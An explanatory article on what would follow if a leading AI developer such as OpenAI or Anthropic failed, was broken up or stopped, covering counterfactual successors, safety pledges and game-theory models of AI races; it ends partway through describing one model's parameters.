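# What happens when a leading AI developer is displaced: successors, competition and market concentration

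## What displacing a leading AI developer means

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Displacing one means removing it or permanently weakening it. The company could run out of money, lose its staff or choose to stop, a court could break it up, or a government could shut it out. People disagree about whether this would make AI development safer, because other companies would take over much of the displaced company's work.

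If a leading AI company stopped work tomorrow, who would be doing its work next year, and how carefully? That work includes training the next model, serving customers, employing researchers and lobbying governments, and different rivals could take over different parts of it. Whoever ends up in the company's old position is its counterfactual successor, called "counterfactual" because identifying the successor means imagining a world without the company.

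### The companies at the front

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which focuses on risks at this frontier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a plan in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. That number gives a rough idea of how many companies see themselves as possible frontier developers.

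As of December 2026, the two leading AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gives their models the same overall score and values each company at more than a trillion dollars. Google (Gemini) and Meta (Muse) pay for their models with money from older businesses, and xAI (Grok) belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which makes GLM. The best-known European developer is France's Mistral, which is far smaller than the five American companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI within a ten-day period in November.

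The lead is the gap in capability between the leading developer and the next, usually stated in months. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. A large lead and high concentration do not always occur together, since a company may have the best model but few customers, or many customers but a weaker model.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to spend less on safety, or to release sooner, because there are rewards for arriving first. If a developer spends an extra month on testing, a rival may release during that month. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, remarks that the companies do not like to call it a race in public, but he thinks it is one.

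Training an AI model sets billions of numbers, called its weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most leading developers keep theirs secret. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify the model, and it stays in circulation whatever happens to the company. Some open-weight models are now good enough to count as substitutes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

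### Five ways for a company to go

**Insolvency.** The Economist's *Much of AI boom depends on one company* (October 2025) imagined OpenAI going bust. OpenAI's 149 investors would lose their stakes, though 45 of them also backed Anthropic. Its 4,500 employees would easily find other work. Oracle, which rents out data centres, would lose $300 billion of promised business. Few of the chips would stand idle, because other companies were already queuing for them and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures for nearly all the chip designers, could not expand fast enough. Most of what OpenAI uses would therefore pass to its competitors fairly quickly.

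The Economist called the risk manageable unless the failure came about because the technology itself had disappointed. The investor Steve Eisman is more pessimistic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*, he said in October 2026 that an OpenAI bankruptcy would put the United States into recession at once. They disagree partly about the cause. Eisman also worries that demand for AI will weaken across the board, which is close to The Economist's exception. The cause also affects succession, because the customers and backers of a mismanaged company go to its rivals, but if they have lost confidence in AI as a whole, rivals gain much less and every developer slows down.

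*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic, then worth some $60 billion, as a possible exception. That estimate is now out of date. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Its exposure now comes from its commitments to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. The September cash covers that first year nearly twice over but is far less than the total, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing. OpenAI is in a similar position, with commitments that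 Parekh puts at $750 billion.

The fate of the weights is harder to predict. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide from the American law firm Baker Donelson, explains that the law protects weights, if at all, mostly as trade secrets. That protection depends on the company having kept them secret, and a firm in distress has often cut its security staff. A bankruptcy court can let a buyer take the assets free of old debts, and it can restrict the sale of personal data if the sale would break the company's own privacy policy. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide from the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that no court has decided whether a model remains lawful to use once the licences for its training data have lapsed. Both guides cover checks on privacy, licences and ownership, but neither mentions checking how carefully the buyer would run the model.

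Weights also lose commercial value quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and mid-November 2026, about one a week. A bankrupt developer's best model would probably sell for little after a year in court, though a careless buyer or a thief could still do harm with it.

In a **break-up**, a court or competition authority divides the company. Its staff, chips and customers have to be divided between the parts, but each part can take a complete copy of the weights. Investors would normally end up with shares in both. The result could be two frontier developers, or two companies that each have too little computing power to stay at the frontier. An authority could also leave the developer whole but separate it from its source of funding. Google's AI division, for example, would be a different competitor without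 Google's advertising income. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the November offer price. An order to sell those stakes would strain Anthropic's financing, even though its engineers would stay where they are.

**Government exclusion.** A state can bar a company from public contracts, from exporting its models or from buying chips. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the first half of 2026, and that the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of its models in late June. An excluded company keeps its weights, most of its staff and, unless the ban extends to chips, its computing power. However, Anthropic has warned investors that hostile visa decisions could affect its employees. Investors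 may demand better terms or stay away. Theiggest loss is the customers the company can no longer serve, who need another supplier quickly. A commercial dispute gives some idea of how much time they might have. In late August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, and Kilo, another coding-tool vendor, calculated that users had about ten weeks to test their systems with a different provider.

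In a **mass departure**, employees leave but the company keeps its property. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, according to its share prospectus, as cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a few hundred key employees left, the company would still own its weights, cash and chip contracts, but it might lack the knowledge to build its next model. Customers would notice little at first because the existing models would keep working. The departing employees would take their methods, but not the weights, to a rival or to a new company with new backers. A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic this way, and in November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive.

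A firm that stops voluntarily may keep its assets idle, whereas a bankrupt firm's assets go up for sale. It can lock away its model weights, train no new models and keep its computing power from rivals. A voluntary stop is therefore the only kind of displacement that could deliberately take a large amount of capacity out of use.

It would be expensive for Anthropic to stop training new models, since thezvi reports that it owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". The company could save money by returning or subletting the capacity, but then somebody else would train on it. Shareholders could not easily overrule the founders, who together control 50.1 per cent of the vote, but customers and staff could leave. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a paper by OpenAI's own economists, found that weekly requests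 to the company's large reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, against 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. Customers whose use of these models is growing that fast would not stay long with a supplier whose models had stopped improving, and researchers who want to build new models would look for work elsewhere.

Much depends on whether the company stops alone. Under unilateral restraint, one developer slows or stops while its rivals remain free to continue, whereas a common rule binds all of them at once. Anthropic has supported both. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company favoured a slowdown if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it. thezvi likewise reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development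 on its own. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the share sale, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over the safety of its systems and not to bend to business pressure. These positions conflict once a rival is about to release something better, and outsiders then have little evidence beyond the company's word of what it will do.

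### Four effects to add up

Each kind of displacement acts on safety through the same four channels.

Displacing a leading developer slows the overall pace of AI development only to the extent that it takes people, chips or money out of use, or makes them less productive. Insolvency and mass departure mostly move these resources elsewhere, with some months lost in the transition. As long as chips are scarce, another developer will buy any that one gives up.

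Displacing a developer can also change how careful the leading developers are on average, even if no company alters its habits. Suppose three developers of equal size spend 10, 6 and 2 per cent of their budgets on safety. The average, weighted by size, is 6 per cent. If the most careful one is removed and the other two share its business equally, the average drops to 4. It drops to about 4.7 if the middle one takes all the business, and to about 3.3 if the least careful one does. If the least careful one is removed instead and its business is shared equally, the average rises to 8. Spending is only a crude measure of care, and the average may be the wrong thing to track. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, what matters is the least careful leading developer, which in this example still spends 2 per cent after the most careful one is removed.

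Displacement may also change how intensely the remaining companies compete. With one fewer competitor, they may feel less pressure to hurry. But if the displaced company was well ahead, its pursuers may now be level and compete harder because each has a real chance of coming first. The effect depends on which company is displaced. If Parekh is right that the frontier is a "two-horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic, the loss of either would leave the other with a comfortable lead, while the loss of Meta would change the competition between them very little.

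The political response is the hardest effect to foresee, and it could outweigh the rest. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI, its own or not, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. An accident that brought down one developer might therefore slow all its rivals by prompting new laws, whereas a quiet closure might have no political effect. If Eisman is right about the recession, governments would instead have strong reasons to rescue the failing company or to shield the survivors from rules. A displaced company also stops lobbying. Amodei recently set out five things that AI legislation should contain, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Whether losing a company's lobbying does harm, in this case or that of OpenAI or Meta, depends on how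 good its proposals are and how far they suit the company itself.

These effects can easily work against each other. Suppose a fairly careful developer stops by choice and keeps its chips idle. The field slows down, but the developers still working are less careful on average. Two people who agree on every fact about the company could still disagree about whether this is good, if one thinks the danger comes mainly from speed and the other thinks it depends on who builds the most powerful systems first.

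### Why there is so little direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no leading frontier developer has disappeared. The four big American developers in Amar Ujala's count released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, and xAI has changed owners without closing. According to Baker Donelson, the first prominent AI insolvency of the present boom was in June 2025, when Builder.ai's parent company became insolvent. Builder.ai sold a service for making apps and was never near the frontier. Its case was largely about allegations of fraud, so it did little to settle how a court would treat a valuable set of model weights.

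Even a real collapse would not settle what happens when a leading AI developer is displaced. Observers would see what the surviving companies did next, but not what they would have done if the failed company had still been there. Observers would also have trouble applying the lesson to the next case, because a company with nearly $900 billion of commitments would not fail in the way a start-up worth $60 billion might have failed a year or two before. So the evidence has to come from less direct sources: companies that survived a crisis, mathematical models, experiments in which people take part in simulated races, and industries where a leader failed.

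## Would a worse developer take its place? The main arguments

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models also warn that those models could cause a catastrophe. When people ask why they carry on, the usual answer is that somebody less careful would do the work if they stopped. That answer relies on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work anyway if one actor stopped. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

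1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any single company does.
2. Whoever took the careful company's place would be less careful.
3. By staying at the frontier, the careful company makes its rivals more careful, does safety research that would not otherwise happen, or helps to bring about better laws.

If all three claims are true, the world gets more dangerous when the careful company leaves. A defender of the argument could drop the claim about influence, since it would be bad enough if a careless company took the lead. The careful company's influence can also do harm, because one more strong competitor may make the others hurry.

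In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), Anthropic argued there that powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does, so safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier rather than leave it to less cautious rivals.

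Any developer can say this about itself, though, and they can't all be right. OpenAI's founders said it with Google in mind, six years before some of their own staff left to found Anthropic.

### Two companies founded as safer rivals

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the strongest AI research group, and Altman proposed a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world. The May message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that became public largely through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. OpenAI has also published a message from that November, in which Altman planned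 bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

OpenAI affected DeepMind's behaviour even before its public launch. On the morning of the launch, in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be really bad news, which he was not confident of preventing. Fortune (2024) quoted another email in which he argued that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small.

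Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI, by most accounts because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. They had already done much to speed up the field. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that members of the founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The same team led the training of GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

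The delayed release of Claude is a small case that fits the replaceability argument well. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began selling Claude once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed. By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and the public got a capable chatbot perhaps half a year later than it might have.

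Neither group displaced the leader that worried it. Google and OpenAI are both still at the frontier. Each founding added a competitor, and the two newcomers now lead the field.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models is research. It argued in 2023 that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must produce compelling evidence, which would probably require having such models. Anthropic admitted that this kind of safety research may speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

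The company tried to manage that drawback with a Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched levels of capability with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing.

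Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the replaceability argument as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

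Anthropic's remaining promises are conditional and cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has already made a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to catch up but need not delay.

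Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. The replaceability argument is about exactly this case, so Anthropic has in effect made the argument into a rule. This case is also the most likely one, since Parekh scores the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic as equal. The July 2026 version of the policy still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

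OpenAI once made a more radical promise in its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

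In this kind of displacement, the company would pick its own successor. OpenAI's staff and chips would go to the project it judged careful rather than to the highest bidder, which would largely remove the worry about a worse successor. The weakness is that OpenAI itself would decide which project is careful. In a close race each company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the odds of AGI within two years. The charter also contains a version of the influence premise, since OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough.

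OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that the company will no longer step aside. That is a little stronger than the text supports, because Altman does not withdraw the promise, and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Still, OpenAI could work with others on these problems and keep competing, and the new document sets no condition under which it would step aside.

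### Was the race inevitable?

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say the claim of inevitability was false when the founders first relied on it. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google did not fully commit to building very large ones until ChatGPT alarmed its management. Few other companies would have spent enormous sums on an unproven idea. On this view, OpenAI took the risk, the future founders of Anthropic did much of the technical work, and their published scaling laws gave every competitor a reason to follow. These critics conclude that both companies, in trying to get ahead of careless developers, started the race several years earlier than it would otherwise have begun.

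Defenders reply that computing power was getting cheaper and that somebody else would have tried the same thing before long. Nobody can test the second claim. But the critics still have an argument even if AI would have arrived anyway, because a delay of a few years is valuable if safety researchers can use the time.

Even if the critics are right about this history, it is a stronger argument against founding a safer rival than for closing one now. In 2015 a handful of organisations could have attempted what OpenAI did. By 2025 a dozen companies had published plans for managing frontier risks, and all of them knew that the method worked and that customers would pay. If a developer closed today, those companies and their knowledge would remain. The founders may have helped make their premise true, although it was doubtful when they first used it.

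### Closing down as a warning

Some critics want a leading developer to shut down anyway, and to say publicly that it is doing so because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. They don't much mind which company does it. They argue that governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing for that reason, and that other developers would see that restraint was possible. They admit that a shutdown probably wouldn't bring about good regulation by itself, but they think it has a better chance than racing while doing some safety research. In a milder version, the company stops building new models and spends its remaining resources on safety research and on getting others to agree to slow down.

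Whether this could work depends partly on what kind of game the companies are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would be better off if all slowed down. But each does better by racing, whatever the others do, so if one stops, the rest have no new reason to stop.

The developers' own statements suggest a different game. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, has called for developers to coordinate a slowdown. If each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, they lack trust, and one of them might build some by making a large sacrifice first.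 Those who favour a shutdown have this second game in mind. Their opponents are usually concerned about China. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in AI.

There are practical objections too. Most of the company's researchers would soon be working for rivals, and the company would no longer take part in discussions about standards and legislation. The milder version might not last long either, since the company would be losing customers while still paying for its cloud contracts.

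I find the objection about evidence harder to answer than any of these, and the best illustration comes from OpenAI itself.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it accused him of not being "consistently candid" but offered no proof. The staff revolted, and he was back within days. A developer that closed without showing evidence of the danger that led it to close could expect a similar reception. Sceptics would guess that it had run out of money or that the AI boom was ending.

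A more convincing warning would take longer. The company would first find that several independent safeguards had failed on its newest model, try every repair it could think of, and let outside testers check the results. Next it would show rivals that their models probably had the same fault, and only then ask legislators to stop all developers. Anthropic planned something like this in 2023, when it wrote that if safety proved unsolvable, its role would be to provide the evidence and sound the alarm.

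Such evidence has been hard to get. Anthropic (2026), explaining the new policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. A careful developer that keeps operating to produce such evidence may therefore never have any that persuades anyone, while closing without it would show that the developer is sincere but not that it is right.

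### How long promises last

The claim that a successor would be worse depends on the careful company still being careful when it matters. Critics point out that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and that OpenAI's newest principles omit the promise to step aside. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. If commercial pressure reduces every developer's caution to about the same level, it matters much less which of them is in front.

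Anthropic defends the change by arguing that promising to pause unilaterally was a mistake, and that a company should correct its mistakes openly. It did publish the change and its reasons. It also honoured an earlier, costly part of the policy by introducing stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. But it rewrote the pledge before its models reached the higher capability levels at which a pause would have been most expensive. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in that position has changed its mind or given in to pressure, since it would publish much the same document in either case.

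Broken promises don't refute the premise by themselves, because a company can fall short of its own standards and still be more careful than whichever rival would replace it. An episode from early 2026 shows how quickly a substitute can appear. Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and on 28 February OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Taking the work had a downside for OpenAI, as Desmarais adds that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude.

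### Influence on rivals, research and law

Anthropic hoped that its scaling policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It now claims partial success, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such plans. GovAI agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. The timing makes some influence plausible, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example.

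Anthropic's past influence is a weaker reason for it to stay than it looks, because the laws and rival frameworks it influenced would remain after it left. The world would lose only the company's future influence. That influence could also weaken rivals' policies, since rivals that copied a strict policy can also copy a looser one.

The evidence on future laws is thin. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A warning from a successful developer may be taken more seriously than one from a campaigner. But Anthropic had conceded in February that safety had made little progress in federal politics. The designer Andy Matuschak raised a more basic doubt in his notes on *Core views*, writing that Anthropic had not explained why other developers would take notice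 of its safety work, or how it would resist its own incentives to speed up.

Critics respond that researchers can do plenty of safety research on existing models, and that a company without a frontier model could negotiate access to someone else's. This argument has become stronger since 2023 because outsiders can now study capable open-weight models. But it doesn't cover problems that appear first in the newest secret models, or in the way their developers train them. A careful developer's research contribution therefore depends on how many important problems are of this kind and whether its rivals would look for them.

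### An illustration with three developers

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that developers A, B and C are racing to build an AI system powerful enough to be catastrophic. Their chances of arriving first are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If A gets there first the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, if B does it is 15 per cent, and if C does it is 25 per cent. The total risk is

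0.40 × 10% + 0.35 × 15% + 0.25 × 25% = 15.5%.

If A is removed and B and C split its chance in proportion to their own, B's chance rises to 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.58, and C's to about 0.42. The total risk becomes 19.2 per cent. To keep the total risk at its original level, the removal would also have to cut the risk from B and C by about 19 per cent each, to roughly 12 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C.

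Removing C instead lowers the total to 12.3 per cent. If nothing else changes, removing a developer raises the total whenever that developer's own risk is below the present average. B's 15 per cent is just under the average of 15.5, so removing B raises the total slightly, to 15.8. A and B could therefore both use the replaceability argument correctly, but C would be wrong to use it, even if C sincerely believed it.

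The table shows what happens to the removal of A when one assumption changes at a time.

| Changed assumption | Premise in dispute | Risk with A | Risk without A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 15.5% | 19.2% |
| A's departure has a one-in-five chance of leading to a lasting worldwide halt | Somebody will build it anyway | 15.5% | 15.3% |
| B takes over all of A's chance | The successor would be worse | 15.5% | 17.5% |
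| C takes over all of A's chance | The successor would be worse | 15.5% | 21.5% |
| A's own risk is really 20% | The successor would be worse | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| B and C become a tenth riskier without A's example | A's presence changes rivals | 15.5% | 21.1% |
| B and C become a fifth safer without A's pressure | A's presence changes rivals | 15.5% | 15.3% |

People who favour a shutdown as a warning are counting on it to bring about the worldwide halt. With these numbers, their argument holds only if the chance of a halt is at least about one in five, assuming that the halt itself carries no risk. People who distrust company promises suspect that A's real figure is closer to 20 per cent than to 10. Those who blame OpenAI and Anthropic for speeding up the race think that B and C would be safer without competition from A. Anthropic's hope of a race to the top implies that they would be riskier.

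## Models of how the number of developers affects risk

When one developer leaves a race, the others may relax or compete harder for its place. Researchers have used game theory to work out which is more likely. They specify each developer's goals and options, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. In most of these models, risk falls when there are fewer developers. But how much the risk changes, and sometimes whether it rises or falls, depends on which developer leaves and what happens to its chips and staff.

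The models share the assumption behind race dynamics, that safety costs time.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

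A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between teams that don't hate each other, if the winner takes nearly the whole market.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, differences in skill between teams are usually bigger than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. If µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes precautions.

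The simplest version has n teams, none of which knows its own capability or anyone else's. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains d × s × e/µ. Its loss is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

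s = µ/(e × n),

or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The gain from cutting corners does not depend on the number of teams, but the loss shrinks as n grows, because a team with many rivals seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness. Each team therefore chooses less safety when there are more of them.

In a second version, each team knows only its own capability. In a third, every team knows the capability of all the others. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety depends on its lead in capability over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than that lead. The leader can raise its own safety as far as the lead divided by e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

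Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 61% |

Removing one team lowers the risk in every row. More surprisingly, the risk in these rows rises as the teams learn more. At low enmity and low µ, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is still the safest. The 2013 paper suggested that real teams were close to the first row, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now publish benchmark scores with each release, so the last row is probably the better guide.

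More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that merging teams usually helps, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

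These figures are averages over random capabilities, whereas a displacement removes one particular company. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, everyone knows these values, and e = 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Removing the leader leaves the other two 0.4 apart, and the chance falls to 60 per cent. Removing the runner-up instead lowers it to 40 per cent, while removing the weakest team changes nothing. But if the capabilities were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, removing the leader would raise the chance from 60 per cent to 100 per cent, because the remaining two would be level. So even in this model, having fewer teams can increase the danger if the company that leaves was well ahead of rivals that were close to each other.

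Reducing enmity can help as much as reducing the number of teams. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit. If each developer pledges half the prize and values money given away at 60 per cent of money kept, their formula lowers an enmity of 1 to about 0.63. With three teams, µ = 2 and everyone's capability known, this cuts the chance of disaster from 53 per cent to 38 per cent, slightly more than removing one team would.

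### Speed, safety and a fixed pool of resources

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budgets, so the model can't show what happens when a rival takes over a failed company's chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first. Putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) but delays AGI's arrival.

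When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share of them goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Consolidation has the opposite effect.

The paper also finds a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

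Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that doom is worth −300 to every firm, and that building AGI carries a 30 per cent chance of doom. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it with the same risk, a firm that stays out can expect −0.3 × 300 = −90, which is much worse than the −20 it can expect from winning the race.

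Reducing the number of developers to two doesn't settle whether they will race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in a two-firm model, where both firms deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two evenly matched firms may both pause while their capabilities are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but that they race once their capabilities are far beyond it.

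In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the chance of doom if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm spends part of the extra resources on safety, but raises it if there are more firms than that. Dziuda therefore suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

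### Gan's hurdle for slowing down

Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of adding or removing a developer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for research into more capable models. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

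The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might happen. Gan adds it up over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent.

Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if the whole industry takes one month longer. A delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it also leaves the world exposed to today's systems for another month. V is positive only if the learning outweighs the exposure. V is positive with Gan's main settings, and it gets larger as the race gets faster.

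A developer's decision also depends on five other quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of value a developer loses by being paid a month later.
- P is the prize for commercial leadership, which one developer wins.
- B is what each developer is worth without the prize, provided there is no catastrophe.
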